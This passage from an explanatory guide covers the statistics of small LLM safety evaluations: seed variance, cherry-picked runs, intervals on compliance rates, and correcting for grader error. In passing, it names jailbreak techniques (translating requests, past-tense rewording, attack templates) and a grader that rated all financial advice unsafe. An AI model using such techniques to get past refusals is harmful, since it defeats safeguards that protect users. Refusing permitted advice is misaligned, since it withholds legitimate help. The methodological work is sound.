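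He trained a network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times for each of four training lengths, changing only the seed. At the longest, 64 epochs, accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points and a gap of 1.4 points between the best and worst runs. He then split the 10,000 test images into two halves. If some seeds produced better networks, the runs that did well on one half should also do well on the other. But the top quarter of runs on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points, and the single best run on the first half did no better than average on the second.

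The reason is that the networks' errors were close to independent. Over many runs, each image has its own error rate, and whether a given network gets one image wrong says almost nothing about whether it gets another one wrong. In one example, 36.2% of the networks classified the first picture correctly and 60.7% the second. Independence predicts that 21.97% would get both right, and 21.83% did. If all errors behave like this, the standard deviation of the score between runs is

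$$SD = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i(1-e_i)}$$

where *n* is the number of test items and *e* is the share of runs that get item *i* wrong. For the 64-epoch networks, the formula predicts 0.145 points, against 0.149 measured. From the small excess, Jordan estimated how much the networks differed in true accuracy, meaning their accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images. That standard deviation was only 0.033 points.

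His result has exceptions that matter for safety studies. After only four epochs of training, the standard deviation in true accuracy was 0.52 points, so the networks did differ in quality. When he fine-tuned the language model BERT-large 1,000 times on a sentence-comparison task, the standard deviation was 2.08 points, compared with 0.21 for the smaller and more stable BERT-base. Real differences also appeared on test images unlike the training images. For ImageNet classifiers, the standard deviation in true accuracy rose from 0.034 points on the usual test set to 0.257 on a set of sketches.

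Fraser and colleagues' study was much closer to these exceptions than to the standard case. They fine-tuned briefly on everyday questions and tested on harmful requests. Chance on individual prompts probably can't explain all of their widest gap. If five models had the same true compliance rate of about 78% and independent errors on 440 prompts, their scores would have a standard deviation of at most 2.0 points, and the highest and lowest would typically be less than 5 points apart. The observed gap was 9 points. Some of it is luck, because it was the widest among many comparisons, but the seeds probably produced models that differed in how harmful they were.

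So the two studies are compatible. The spread between seeds on a fixed test set combines real differences between models with chance differences in which items each model fails. Long, stable training on familiar data leaves little real difference between models, while a small test set adds a lot of chance variation.

With 40 items, the chance part is large. Suppose that a newly fine-tuned model, whatever its seed, has a 50% chance of complying with each of ten borderline prompts and a 3% chance with each of the other thirty. Its average compliance rate is just under 15%, and Jordan's formula gives a standard deviation between runs of 4.6 points, or nearly two prompts. This is smaller than the standard error of 5.6 points because the prompts stay the same from run to run. Even though all seeds are equally good, the team would regularly see one run with 4 compliances and another with 8.

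If the seeds produced models of different quality, with a standard deviation of 3 points in their true rates, the total spread would rise from 4.6 to only about 5.5 points. A handful of runs on 40 prompts would be too few to tell these two situations apart. With 500 prompts of the same kind, the spread due to chance would shrink to 1.3 points, and real differences of 3 points would be visible. Another option is to use Jordan's split and check whether seeds that look safe on one set of prompts also look safe on a second. If they do, the differences are at least partly real.

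A spread between seeds on 40 items is therefore best read as measuring how unstable a single score is on those items. It doesn't show that some seeds produce safer models, or what would happen with other prompts.

### Which sources of variation matter most

To rank the sources of randomness in training, Bouthillier and colleagues used five tasks, including image classification, text classification with BERT and predicting how protein fragments bind. For each source, they ran the procedure 200 times, varying only that source. One source was the data, which they varied by repeatedly drawing new training and test sets at random from the examples they had.

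The choice of data caused the most variance. Initial weights generally caused less than half as much. Data order caused about as much as initial weights, and so did the search for good training settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights. In the three classification tasks, the limited number of test items could explain most of the variation from the data, which agrees with Jordan.

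A common practice is to repeat training with new initial weights, keep everything else fixed and average the scores. Bouthillier and colleagues found that this makes the average only slightly more reliable. In the task where it helped most, averaging many such runs was about as reliable as averaging two repetitions of the complete procedure, because runs that share a test set and training choices also share any error those introduce. Changing every source of variation except the training settings worked much better without more computing. Depending on the task, averaging 100 of these runs was as reliable as averaging between 2 and 100 complete repetitions. The 100 runs took 21 hours, while 100 complete repetitions, each with its own search for settings, took 1,070 hours.

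The invented team should therefore change the initial weights, data order and answer-sampling seed for each new run. Using the same data order "for fairness" would make the runs more alike without making their average more accurate.

Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, examined 85 recent papers on language processing and found risky uses of seeds in more than half. These included using a single fixed seed for replicability and comparing methods by score distributions produced by varying only the seed.

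### How little a few seeds reveal

Three seeds are a common compromise, and they give a usable average. As an estimate of the spread, they are close to worthless. If scores follow a normal distribution and *k* runs have an observed standard deviation *s*, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from

$$s\sqrt{\frac{k-1}{\chi^2_{0.975}}} \quad \text{to} \quad s\sqrt{\frac{k-1}{\chi^2_{0.025}}}$$

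where the two values under the fraction lines are standard percentiles of the chi-squared distribution with *k* − 1 degrees of freedom. Any statistics package will supply them.

| Number of runs | True standard deviation, as a multiple of the observed one | If the observed value is 4.6 points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 to 6.3 | 2.4 to 28.9 points |
| 5 | 0.6 to 2.9 | 2.8 to 13.2 points |
| 10 | 0.7 to 1.8 | 3.2 to 8.4 points |
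| 20 | 0.8 to 1.5 | 3.5 to 6.7 points |

The upper end of these intervals matters more, because an unstable procedure will sometimes produce three similar results by luck, such as 6, 6 and 7 compliances. The intervals are approximate, since the normal distribution only roughly fits scores that move in steps of 2.5 points.

*Safety for Whom?* (2026), a paper on training models to refuse more selectively, compares seeds 42 and 123 for three training recipes on an 8B model, at nearly every epoch from 1 to 12. The rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests differed between the seeds by at most 2.3 points. On XSTest, which measures whether a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, the largest difference was 8 points. Two seeds are enough to show that XSTest results can vary a lot, but they are weak evidence that the unsafe-answer rate is stable. With only two runs, the true standard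 deviation could be anywhere from 0.45 to 32 times the observed one, and checking the same two runs at many epochs does not make those comparisons independent.

A team that has enough compute for only three seeds should still run all three. It would notice if a training run failed completely, and an average of three scores varies less than a single score. The team should report all three scores and avoid describing the method as stable.

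### How choosing the best run misleads

Now suppose the invented team fine-tunes with five seeds and reports only the model with the lowest compliance rate. If the runs differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points, the lowest of the five is on average 1.16 standard deviations below a typical run, so it will look about 5.3 points safer. A method with a typical compliance rate of 15% would be reported as having a rate of just under 10%.

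| Runs to choose from | Average advantage of the best, in standard deviations | Average advantage in the 40-prompt study |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.6 points |
| 3 | 0.85 | 3.9 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.3 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.1 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 8.6 points |

If a team compares one run of the original model with the best of five runs of a fine-tune that has no effect, the fine-tune will usually seem to help.

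The best-known demonstration is Picard (2021), *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*. He trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 seeds, for 30 seconds each. The average accuracy was 90.02% with a standard deviation of only 0.23 points, but the worst seed gave 89.01% and the best 90.83%. He notes that people in computer vision would consider a gap of 1.8 points significant and might publish a paper about it. He also fine-tuned three larger pretrained networks on ImageNet with 50 seeds each. The standard deviations fell to about 0.1 points, but the best and worst seeds were still around 0.5 points apart.

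Chance is enough to explain the winning seed's accuracy, since the highest of 10,000 draws from a normal distribution with Picard's average and standard deviation would typically be about 90.9%. Picard concluded that some seeds are intrinsically better than others, because the spread did not narrow as training went on. Jordan's later test on separate halves of the images counts against that conclusion, at least for networks trained for long enough.

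Few people search 10,000 seeds on purpose, and Picard was more worried that researchers search without noticing. Someone who changes a setting, retrains and checks the score gets a new random draw each time. Even if the changes have no effect, the best result will look like progress. Competing groups working on the same problem add more draws, and journals and conferences then tend to select the highest scores.

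Choosing the best of several runs can mislead even when no model is being trained. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* tested three fixed models, each with two sets of tools and two temperature settings, in 60,000 attempts overall, and found gaps of 2.2 to 6.0 points between single runs. One agent solved 28.8% of the tasks in its worst run and 32.4% in its best. A developer who ran it several times and published the top score could claim an improvement that came entirely from the choice of run. At the study's median level of variation, a developer would need about nine runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of 2 points.

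The gap between the best and worst runs is a poor summary of variation because it tends to widen as runs are added. If a procedure has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, ten runs will typically span about 4.6 points and three runs about 2.5. The standard deviation doesn't tend to widen this way, so it can be used to compare studies with different numbers of runs.

Researchers sometimes want to know the best or worst result of several attempts. In the same agent study, one configuration solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% on all five. For safety, the chance that a model complies at least once in five tries may matter more than its average compliance rate, because a determined user can ask again. Such measures are legitimate if researchers choose them beforehand, apply them to every model they compare, and label them clearly.

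### Choosing checkpoints, prompts and thresholds

Besides the seed, a team can choose the checkpoint after seeing the scores. If it saves a checkpoint after each of five epochs in each of five runs, it has 25 models to pick from. Neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other, so picking the best model gives a smaller advantage than it would with 25 separate runs, but a larger one than with five. *Safety for Whom?* recommends using the measured trade-off between safety and excessive refusals to decide when to stop training, since more training can reduce refusals of harmless requests but increase compliance with harmful ones. This is sensible as long as the researchers choose the stopping point on one set of prompts and report the score on another.

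A team can also select among system prompts. If it writes eight versions, tries them all on the 40 test prompts and keeps the safest, its score is the best of eight. Removing test items can have a larger effect. Suppose the team reads the six requests its fine-tuned model fulfilled and decides that three weren't really harmful. Dropping them lowers the compliance rate from 15% (6 of 40) to 8% (3 of 37). The decision may be right about those three, but the team only looked closely at prompts that hurt its score. It should review all 40 without seeing the model's answers, ideally before the first run.

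The choice of threshold is easy to overlook. Some graders rate harmfulness from 1 to 10, and the researchers decide the lowest rating that counts as compliance. If they try thresholds of 4, 5, 6 and 7 and keep the one that gives the widest gap between two models, they have chosen among four results, even though they ran the evaluation only once.

Researchers who test attacks face a similar problem, because the strongest attack on one model may rank first because of that model's particular training run. Chang and colleagues ranked 91 attack templates on each of their models. The best template for one model was also the best for a copy with a different safety-training seed in 67% of pairs, but for a copy with a different pretraining seed in only 27%.

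The usual remedy is to make every choice on validation items and score the chosen model once on separate test items. This works poorly with 40 prompts, because using 20 for choosing and 20 for testing raises the standard error of a 15% compliance rate from 5.6 to 8.0 points. Writing more prompts is better. If the team can't do that, it can avoid choosing by always using the final epoch, one system prompt and a fixed threshold, and by averaging over all its seeds.

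Sampling new answers from the chosen model to the same prompts removes the luck that came from answer sampling, but the model may also have scored best because its weights happen to suit those prompts. Measuring how much of its lead remains without that advantage requires new prompts.

A developer who plans to release one model may have good reason to train several and keep the best. Bethard recommends tuning the seed like any other training setting. Whether this helps depends on how stable the training is. In Jordan's experiments, the 15% of BERT-base runs that scored highest on one set of sentences beat the average on another set by only 0.09 points. Training was unstable for BERT-large, and runs that did well on one set tended to do well on the other. In either case, the developer can make a claim about the released model after testing it on fresh items, but a claim about the method needs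 the average over all the runs.

### Naming the seeds beforehand

Writing a short plan before the first run that counts prevents most of these problems. The team can commit the plan to the code repository, where the commit date shows that it came before the results.

1. List the training seeds, for instance 1 to 5. Any numbers will do, provided that nobody has already seen results from them.
2. Give each run its own answer-sampling seed as well, and let the data order and initial weights change with the training seed.
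3. State which checkpoint, system prompt, test items and grading threshold will produce the main result.
4. Decide what happens when a run fails. If a machine crashes, restart the run with the same seed. If training finishes but the model performs badly, keep the result.
5. Set the number of runs in advance, and don't add seeds because the first few were disappointing. If more runs become necessary, report the original set separately.
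6. Report every score next to its seed, with the average, the standard deviation and the number of runs. Picard also recommends giving the minimum and maximum, which readers can see for themselves when there are only five scores.
7. Say how many earlier runs the team used to develop the method and whether they involved the same test items.

The fourth rule needs particular care in a safety study. A model that produces gibberish after a bad training run complies with no requests, so its 0% compliance rate makes it look like the safest of the set. Someone should read a few answers from every run, and the team should report broken models as broken instead of letting them lower the average compliance rate.

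If the invented team has already finished its study with seed 42 alone, it can still run seeds 1 to 5 under such a plan and report those five as the main result. The first run belongs in the paper too, labelled as the one that prompted the claim. The team might never have written the study up if that run had produced 11 compliances instead of 6.

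## Putting an interval on a score from a few test items

Averaging over several training seeds makes the invented team's score steadier, but every run still uses the same 40 prompts. The rough 95% confidence interval used so far, two standard errors on each side of the estimate, accounts for the choice of prompts but is unreliable with so few, and many safety studies don't have many more.

### How many prompts safety studies use

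Beyer and colleagues put the usual size of a safety test set at 100 to 500 harmful prompts. Among the sets they list, AdvBench has 520 harmful prompts, HarmBench 400, StrongREJECT 313, XSTest 200 and JailbreakBench 100. Two older sets have 50 and 40. CoCoNot has 3,528, but it includes requests that some developers wouldn't forbid.

Researchers often use only part of a test set, partly to save computing. At its default settings, one common automated attack runs the model about 256,000 times for each prompt. Beyer and colleagues cite published evaluations on 40, 50, 100 and 159 prompts, and note that researchers often report little about how they chose the prompts. Even with a large set, each score is based on fewer prompts when researchers report results by topic. In SORRY-Bench, for example, a score for one kind of risk is based on about ten requests.

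In an appendix, Beyer and colleagues reanalyse a result that Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2024. Guan's team reported that reasoning models such as o1 complied with fewer harmful requests than existing models and also refused fewer harmless ones. On StrongREJECT, o1 responded safely to 274 of 313 harmful requests and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 247. If the two models were equally safe, a gap that large would arise by chance about 0.4% of the time. On XSTest's 250 harmless requests, o1 answered 232 and Claude 222, a gap that would arise by chance about 12% of the time. At the usual 5% threshold, the public data therefore support the claim about harmful requests but not the one about harmless requests. Beyer and colleagues had to estimate the counts from a published chart. They say the OpenAI paper's overall findings remain sound, because OpenAI also tested on larger internal datasets.

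### How the usual interval works, and where it breaks

Score each answer 1 if the model complies and 0 if it refuses. If the true compliance rate is *θ*, a single answer has variance *θ*(1 − *θ*), and the average of *n* independent answers has variance *θ*(1 − *θ*)/*n*. By the central limit theorem (CLT), the average of many independent results follows an approximately normal distribution, and a normal variable falls within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean 95% of the time. So the observed rate *p* lands within 1.96 standard errors of *θ* in about 95% of studies. A range that extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of *p* captures *θ* equally often:

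$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For the original model's 12 compliances in 40, this gives 15.8% to 44.2%.

The derivation takes two shortcuts. It assumes a normal distribution, although the number of compliances must be a whole number and can't be negative. It also calculates the standard error from *p* because *θ* is unknown, which makes the interval very unreliable near zero. If a model refuses all 40 requests, *p* and the standard error are both 0, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, even though 40 refusals don't prove that the model never complies. With 1, 2 or 3 compliances, the lower limit is negative. For 1 in 40, the interval is −2.3% to 7.3%. Cutting it off at zero leaves the upper limit far too low, since better methods put it at about 13%.

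The usual interval is least reliable for models that rarely comply, which are the models safety researchers most want to certify. If the true compliance rate is 2%, about 45% of new sets of 40 prompts will produce no compliances, and the interval will miss the true rate in each of those cases.

### Three better intervals

The Wilson interval avoids the second shortcut. For each possible true rate, it uses the standard error that this rate would produce, and it keeps every rate that lies within 1.96 of those standard errors from the observed score. If the true rate were 29%, for example, the standard error would be 7.2 points, and an observed 15% would lie just within 1.96 of them. The limits solve a quadratic equation:

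$$\frac{p+\frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

The interval extends further from *p* towards 50% than away from it, stays between 0% and 100%, and still has a sensible width when *p* is 0.

The Clopper-Pearson interval avoids both shortcuts by using exact binomial probabilities. For *k* compliances in *n* prompts, the lower limit is the true rate at which *k* or more compliances would have a probability of 2.5%. The upper limit is the rate at which *k* or fewer would have that probability. Software finds both from the beta distribution, a family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1:

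$$\text{lower} = B(0.025;\ k,\ n-k+1), \qquad \text{upper} = B(0.975;\ k+1,\ n-k)$$

Here *B*(*q*; *a*, *b*) is the value below which a share *q* of the beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b* lies. When *k* is 0, the lower limit is 0. This interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, but it is wider as a result.

The third interval is Bayesian. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a distribution that describes what the analyst considers plausible before seeing the data, and updates it to a posterior. If every rate from 0% to 100% is equally plausible at the start, the posterior is a beta distribution with parameters 1 + *k* and 1 + *n* − *k*, and the interval takes its middle 95%:

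$$B(0.025;\ 1+k,\ 1+n-k) \quad \text{to} \quad B(0.975;\ 1+k,\ 1+n-k)$$

Statisticians call this a credible interval. Given the prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying inside it. Many readers wrongly interpret an ordinary confidence interval this way. The approach also extends to more complicated designs.

| Method | 0 of 40 | 1 of 40 | 6 of 40 | 12 of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 0% to 0% | −2.3% to 7.3% | 3.9% to 26.1% | 15.8% to 44.2% |
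| Wilson | 0% to 8.8% | 0.4% to 12.9% | 7.1% to 29.1% | 18.1% to 45.4% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 8.8% | 0.1% to 13.2% | 5.7% to 29.8% | 16.6% to 46.5% |
| Beta posterior | 0.1% to 8.6% | 0.6% to 12.9% | 7.2% to 29.2% | 18.1% to 45.5% |

In the invented study, the Wilson interval for the compliance rate is 7% to 29% for the fine-tuned model and 18% to 45% for the original. Choosing a different method from the last three moves these limits by only a point or two, which hardly matters when the intervals are more than 20 points wide. The overlap between the intervals doesn't show whether the fine-tuning helped, because both models answered the same prompts and a comparison should take that into account.

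The difference between the methods is clearer in their coverage, the share of studies in which the interval would contain the true rate. For 40 independent prompts, summing binomial probabilities gives each method's exact coverage.

| True compliance rate | Usual | Wilson or Beta posterior | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 55% | 95% | 99% |
| 5% | 87% | 95% | 99% |
| 15% | 94% | 96% | 98% |

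At a true rate of 15%, the usual interval does almost what it promises. At 2% it is barely better than a coin toss.

### What the simulations found

The main study of this problem for language models is by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0% and 100%. For each rate, they generated 200 artificial datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), or 80,000 in total. They calculated several kinds of interval for every dataset, at confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%, and counted how often each kind contained the true rate. Repeating the experiment with five random seeds barely changed the results.

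The usual interval contained the true rate too rarely at all four sizes. Even with 100 items, the 95% version contained it only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap interval also contained the true rate too rarely. The bootstrap draws many new samples from the observed results, with replacement, and takes the middle 95% of their averages. Researchers often use it when they distrust a formula, but it can't produce an outcome that the data don't contain. If the model refused all 40 requests, every resample consists of 40 refusals, so the interval is again 0% to 0%, even with 10,000 resamples, the number Bowyer and colleagues drew.

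The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their stated coverage at every test-set size, while Clopper-Pearson was wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or the Bayesian interval for a single score. In the Python library SciPy, `binomtest(6, 40).proportion_ci(method="wilson")` gives the Wilson interval for a score of 6 out of 40.

Bowyer and colleagues name Miller among the authors who recommend the usual formula, but the two papers disagree less than Bowyer and colleagues' title suggests. Both treat the test items as a sample and recommend error bars on every score, and Bowyer and colleagues accept that the usual formula works on benchmarks with thousands of items. They deliberately give no number at which it becomes safe, since that depends on the data. They argue that the alternatives are as easy to use and perform no worse on large sets and much better on small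 ones. This seems right for a single yes-or-no score, because the Wilson formula takes no more code and using it avoids having to decide whether 100 or 300 items are enough for the usual formula.

Bowyer and colleagues answer the objection that a Bayesian prior can influence the result by using a uniform prior, so that the data determine the interval. A prior based on real knowledge of the model could narrow the interval, but such knowledge is often missing or unreliable, and the choice of prior would be open to dispute. They also tested cases where the uniform prior is wrong, by generating data from models that were mostly good, mostly bad or mostly middling. The Bayesian intervals were too wide in small samples, but this problem shrank quickly as the samples grew, and the intervals' coverage generally stayed at least as good as that of the usual interval.

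The uniform prior has about the same effect as adding one imaginary compliance and one imaginary refusal to the results. If a model complies with none of 40 prompts, the posterior mean is therefore 1 in 42, or 2.4%. For a safety claim, overestimating the compliance rate is better than underestimating it, though a team that believes its model is very safe may find this estimate pessimistic.

### When the model never fails

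Suppose the fine-tuned model had refused all 40 requests. If its true compliance rate is *θ*, the chance of 40 refusals in a row is (1 − *θ*)^40. At *θ* = 2% that chance is 45%, so a perfect score would be unremarkable. It falls to 5% at the rate that solves

$$(1-\theta)^{40} = 0.05, \qquad \theta = 1 - 0.05^{1/40} \approx 7.2\%$$

This is a one-sided 95% upper bound. If the true rate were above 7.2%, a perfect score on 40 prompts would occur less than 5% of the time. The rule of three approximates the bound for *n* prompts as 3/*n*, or 7.5% for 40 prompts, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

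The intervals in the table above reach 8.8% for 0 of 40 because they are two-sided and allow a 2.5% chance of error at each end. The one-sided bound is reasonable when a team only wants to know how bad the rate could be, but the team should say which kind it is reporting.

| Prompts, all refused | One-sided 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 40 | 7.2% | 7.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
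| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

A model that refuses all of the ten or so SORRY-Bench requests for one kind of risk could still have a compliance rate of one in four. To claim a rate below 1%, a team needs to test about 300 unrelated prompts and find that the model complies with none of them. Many published test sets are too small to support that claim, even for a model that never fails on them.

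### Prompts written from one template

All the formulas so far assume that the prompts are independent, meaning that the answer to one doesn't help predict the answer to another. Test authors often break this assumption by writing one request and changing a detail. Beyer and colleagues describe AdvBench and XSTest as highly repetitive, and they point to 20 prompts in HarmfulQA that all ask how to use cultural studies for some harmful end. A model that refuses one of those 20 will probably refuse most of the others.

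Suppose the invented team wrote its 40 prompts from 8 templates, with 5 versions of each. In the extreme case, a model gives the same verdict on all 5 versions, and the study has really asked 8 questions. If the verdicts within a template have a correlation of *ρ* and each template has *m* versions, *n* prompts carry about as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the 40 prompts are worth about 13.

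Miller's remedy is a clustered standard error, which measures how much the results differ between groups of related items. For a yes-or-no score it simplifies to

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{t}(k_t - n_t\,p)^2}$$

where template *t* has *n_t* prompts and *k_t* compliances. If five of the six compliances came from one template and the sixth from another, the standard error would be 11.6 points, about twice the 5.6 points from the ordinary formula. The study would be about as informative as one with nine or ten unrelated prompts. Increases of this size do occur: *evalci* (2026), which describes a Python library for such calculations, cites Miller for clustered standard errors more than three times as large as the ordinary ones.

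But with only 8 templates, the clustered standard error is a noisy estimate. If the six compliances had come from six different templates, the formula would give 3.1 points, less than the ordinary standard error, and the study would look more precise than one with 40 unrelated prompts, most likely by luck. Bowyer and colleagues simulated related questions and found that, in small samples, clustered intervals contained the true value less often than they should, as did Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals, which ignore the grouping. The only method with the right coverage at every sample size was a Bayesian model in which each group has its own success rate, scattered around an overall rate. The model estimates the overall rate and the scatter together, and their paper includes about 20 lines of Python for it.

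The problem is easier to avoid when writing the prompts. Forty requests on 40 different subjects take somewhat more effort to write than 8 templates, but they can provide several times as much information. A team that has already used templates should report how many it used and the number of compliances for each, so readers can see whether a single template produced most of them.

### What none of these intervals cover

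An interval applies only to the kind of prompt that the team sampled. If the team wrote short, direct requests in English, the range of 7% to 29% applies only to requests like those. Beyer and colleagues note that the common test sets consist mostly of such requests, sent as single messages, and that attackers have got past refusals by translating a request or putting it in the past tense. The true rate on those versions could be 60%, and the interval would not reflect that. A larger test set of the same kind would narrow the interval but would not fix this problem.

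Overlap between training and test prompts has a similar effect. The invented team fine-tuned its model on examples of refusals. If the team wrote the 40 test prompts from the same templates as those examples, the model may have learned to refuse that wording, and would then score higher on the test than on unfamiliar requests. Beyer and colleagues recommend fixed, separate sets for training and testing.

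The formulas also take every verdict as correct, although graders make mistakes.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Two numbers describe a grader's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of real compliances that it flags, and specificity is the share of real refusals that it passes. If *θ* is the true compliance rate, the grader flags an answer either because it caught a real compliance or because it raised a false alarm on a refusal, so the expected share of flagged answers is

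$$p = \text{sens} \times \theta + (1-\text{spec})(1-\theta)$$

Solving for *θ* gives the Rogan-Gladen formula, which dates from 1978 and has long served to correct for errors in medical screening tests:

$$\theta = \frac{p+\text{spec}-1}{\text{sens}+\text{spec}-1}$$

With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the invented team's 15% becomes (0.15 + 0.95 − 1)/0.85, or about 12%. So probably 4 or 5 of the 40 answers were real compliances, and the grader caught about 4 of them and added about 2 false alarms. If the specificity is 0.85 instead, the corrected rate is zero. A grader that wrongly flags 15% of refusals would flag 6 out of 40 answers from a model that refused everything, so all 6 answers it flagged here could be false alarms.

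False alarms matter so much here because most answers are refusals. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the uncorrected score is too high whenever the true rate is below

$$\frac{1-\text{spec}}{2-\text{sens}-\text{spec}}$$

and too low above it. For a grader with rates of 0.90 and 0.95, the dividing line is 33%, so a reasonably safe model will look less safe than it is. Attacks that keep trying until one answer counts as a success also benefit from false alarms. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of refusals and an attack samples 100 answers to a prompt, it has a 63% chance of at least one false success.

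The correction needs a calibration set, a number of answers that people have labelled and the grader has labelled too. The two accuracy rates estimated from it are uncertain, and Lee and colleagues include this uncertainty in the standard error:

$$SE = \frac{1}{\text{sens}+\text{spec}-1}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{\text{spec}(1-\text{spec})}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{\text{sens}(1-\text{sens})}{m_1}}$$

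where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of real refusals and real compliances in the calibration set. Suppose the team labels 100 other answers by hand, and the grader passes 57 of 60 refusals and flags 36 of 40 compliances. Its rates are then 0.95 and 0.90, and the standard error rises from 5.6 to 7.3 points. Lee and colleagues' full interval, which adds small adjustments for limited data, runs from 0% to about 29%. The correction has removed a bias, but the team can no longer rule out a true rate near zero.

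In this example, uncertainty about the specificity adds about 20 times as much variance as uncertainty about the sensitivity. A team that tests a fairly safe model should therefore label mostly refusals. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten answers of each kind first, then using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labelling between the two.

The correction becomes unstable if the grader is poor. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the interval can widen sharply when sensitivity and specificity add up to only a little more than 1, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automated grading in customer transactions, concludes that a graded failure rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate unless people have labelled some answers independently. If labelled answers show that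 a grader catches only half of real compliances, the 7.2% bound for 0 of 40 doubles to about 14%.

### How accurate safety graders are

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four open graders on 100 answers from JailbreakBench. Three people had labelled each answer, and their majority vote rated half the answers harmful and half safe. The last column of this table applies the Rogan-Gladen formula to an observed compliance rate of 15%.

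| Grader | Sensitivity | Specificity | What an observed 15% would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.98 | 0.88 | 3% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 4% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.88 | 0.78 | Below zero, so 0% |
| ShieldGemma | 0.50 | 0.90 | 12.5% |

Correcting for grader error lowers the same observed 15% for all four graders, and by about three quarters for the two most accurate ones. These corrections are uncertain because each grader's specificity comes from only 50 safe answers. WildGuard wrongly flagged 6 of them, which gives a Wilson interval of 6% to 24% for its false-positive rate. If the true rate is 6%, the observed 15% becomes about 10%.

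The rates also depend on the style of the answers. Eiras and colleagues had another model rewrite the same 100 answers in different styles, and a person's labels for the new versions agreed almost perfectly with the original labels. When the answers read like stories, the HarmBench classifier missed 36% of the harmful ones, up from 12%, and WildGuard missed 12%, up from 2%. Bullet points slightly improved the accuracy of all four. A correction calibrated on one style of answer can therefore be wrong for another, which matters because fine-tuning often changes a model's style.

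A model trained to refuse may also learn to apologize, which is a particular risk for the invented team. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked 11 language models which of two answers was safer. In one test the answers were identical except that one began with an apology, so the correct verdict was a tie. Most of the graders favoured the answer with the apology. For GPT-4 Turbo, that answer's wins exceeded its losses by 97 percentage points. Command R favoured the answer without the apology, and Command R Plus was almost unaffected. When the answers came from two different models, adding apologies to one model's answers changed its win rate by at most 15 points. These graders compared pairs, whereas the invented team's grader labels one answer at a time, so the size of the effect may differ. But if a fine-tuned model now apologizes before it complies, the team's grader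 may miss more of its compliances than it missed for the original model.

Newer general-purpose models also disagree. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, grade the same answers. The six mostly agreed on violence and other obvious harms. On advice in regulated fields such as finance, Haiku rated most answers unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all, while the other models did not. The study had no human labels, so it can't show which grader was right. Part of the disagreement is plainly about what "safe" means, which a correction formula can't resolve.

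Grader errors can change a published conclusion. On StrongREJECT, an automated grader gave o1 a safety rate of 87.5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 78.9%. When Guan and colleagues had people check the answers, the rates became 92% and 90%, a gap that chance could easily explain. The automated grader had underestimated Claude's safety rate by more than o1's. Beyer and colleagues found similar differences when they compared two popular graders on more than 5 million answers. The gap between the two graders' attack success rates varied by up to 24 percentage points from model to model, even though all the models in that comparison derived from Mistral 7B.

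### Grading forty answers by hand

Correction formulas are most useful when there are too many answers for people to read. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether 65,704 pairs, each drawn from different reviews of the same paper, were similar. With that many pairs, labelling 164 by hand and correcting the rest was a sensible compromise. To calculate the intervals, the study resampled whole papers, since pairs from one paper are related, and varied the grader's accuracy rates within their uncertainty.

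The invented team has 80 answers, 40 from each model. That is fewer than the 100 labels in the calibration example or the 100 or so that Beyer and colleagues recommend checking by hand for any new attack or defence. Two people can label all 80 in an afternoon. They should write down beforehand what counts as compliance, read the answers in mixed order without knowing which model produced them, and report how often they disagreed before settling the differences.

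Suppose people check the grader's labels and decide that one of the fine-tuned model's 6 compliances was really a refusal and that the grader missed no compliances. The corrected count is 5 of 40, or 12.5%, with a Wilson interval of 5% to 26%. This is narrower than the 0% to 29% from the correction formula, and it doesn't depend on how the grader performed on other answers. The interval doesn't account for mistakes people make when checking, but anyone who doubts a label can read the answer.

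## Comparing two models on the same few items

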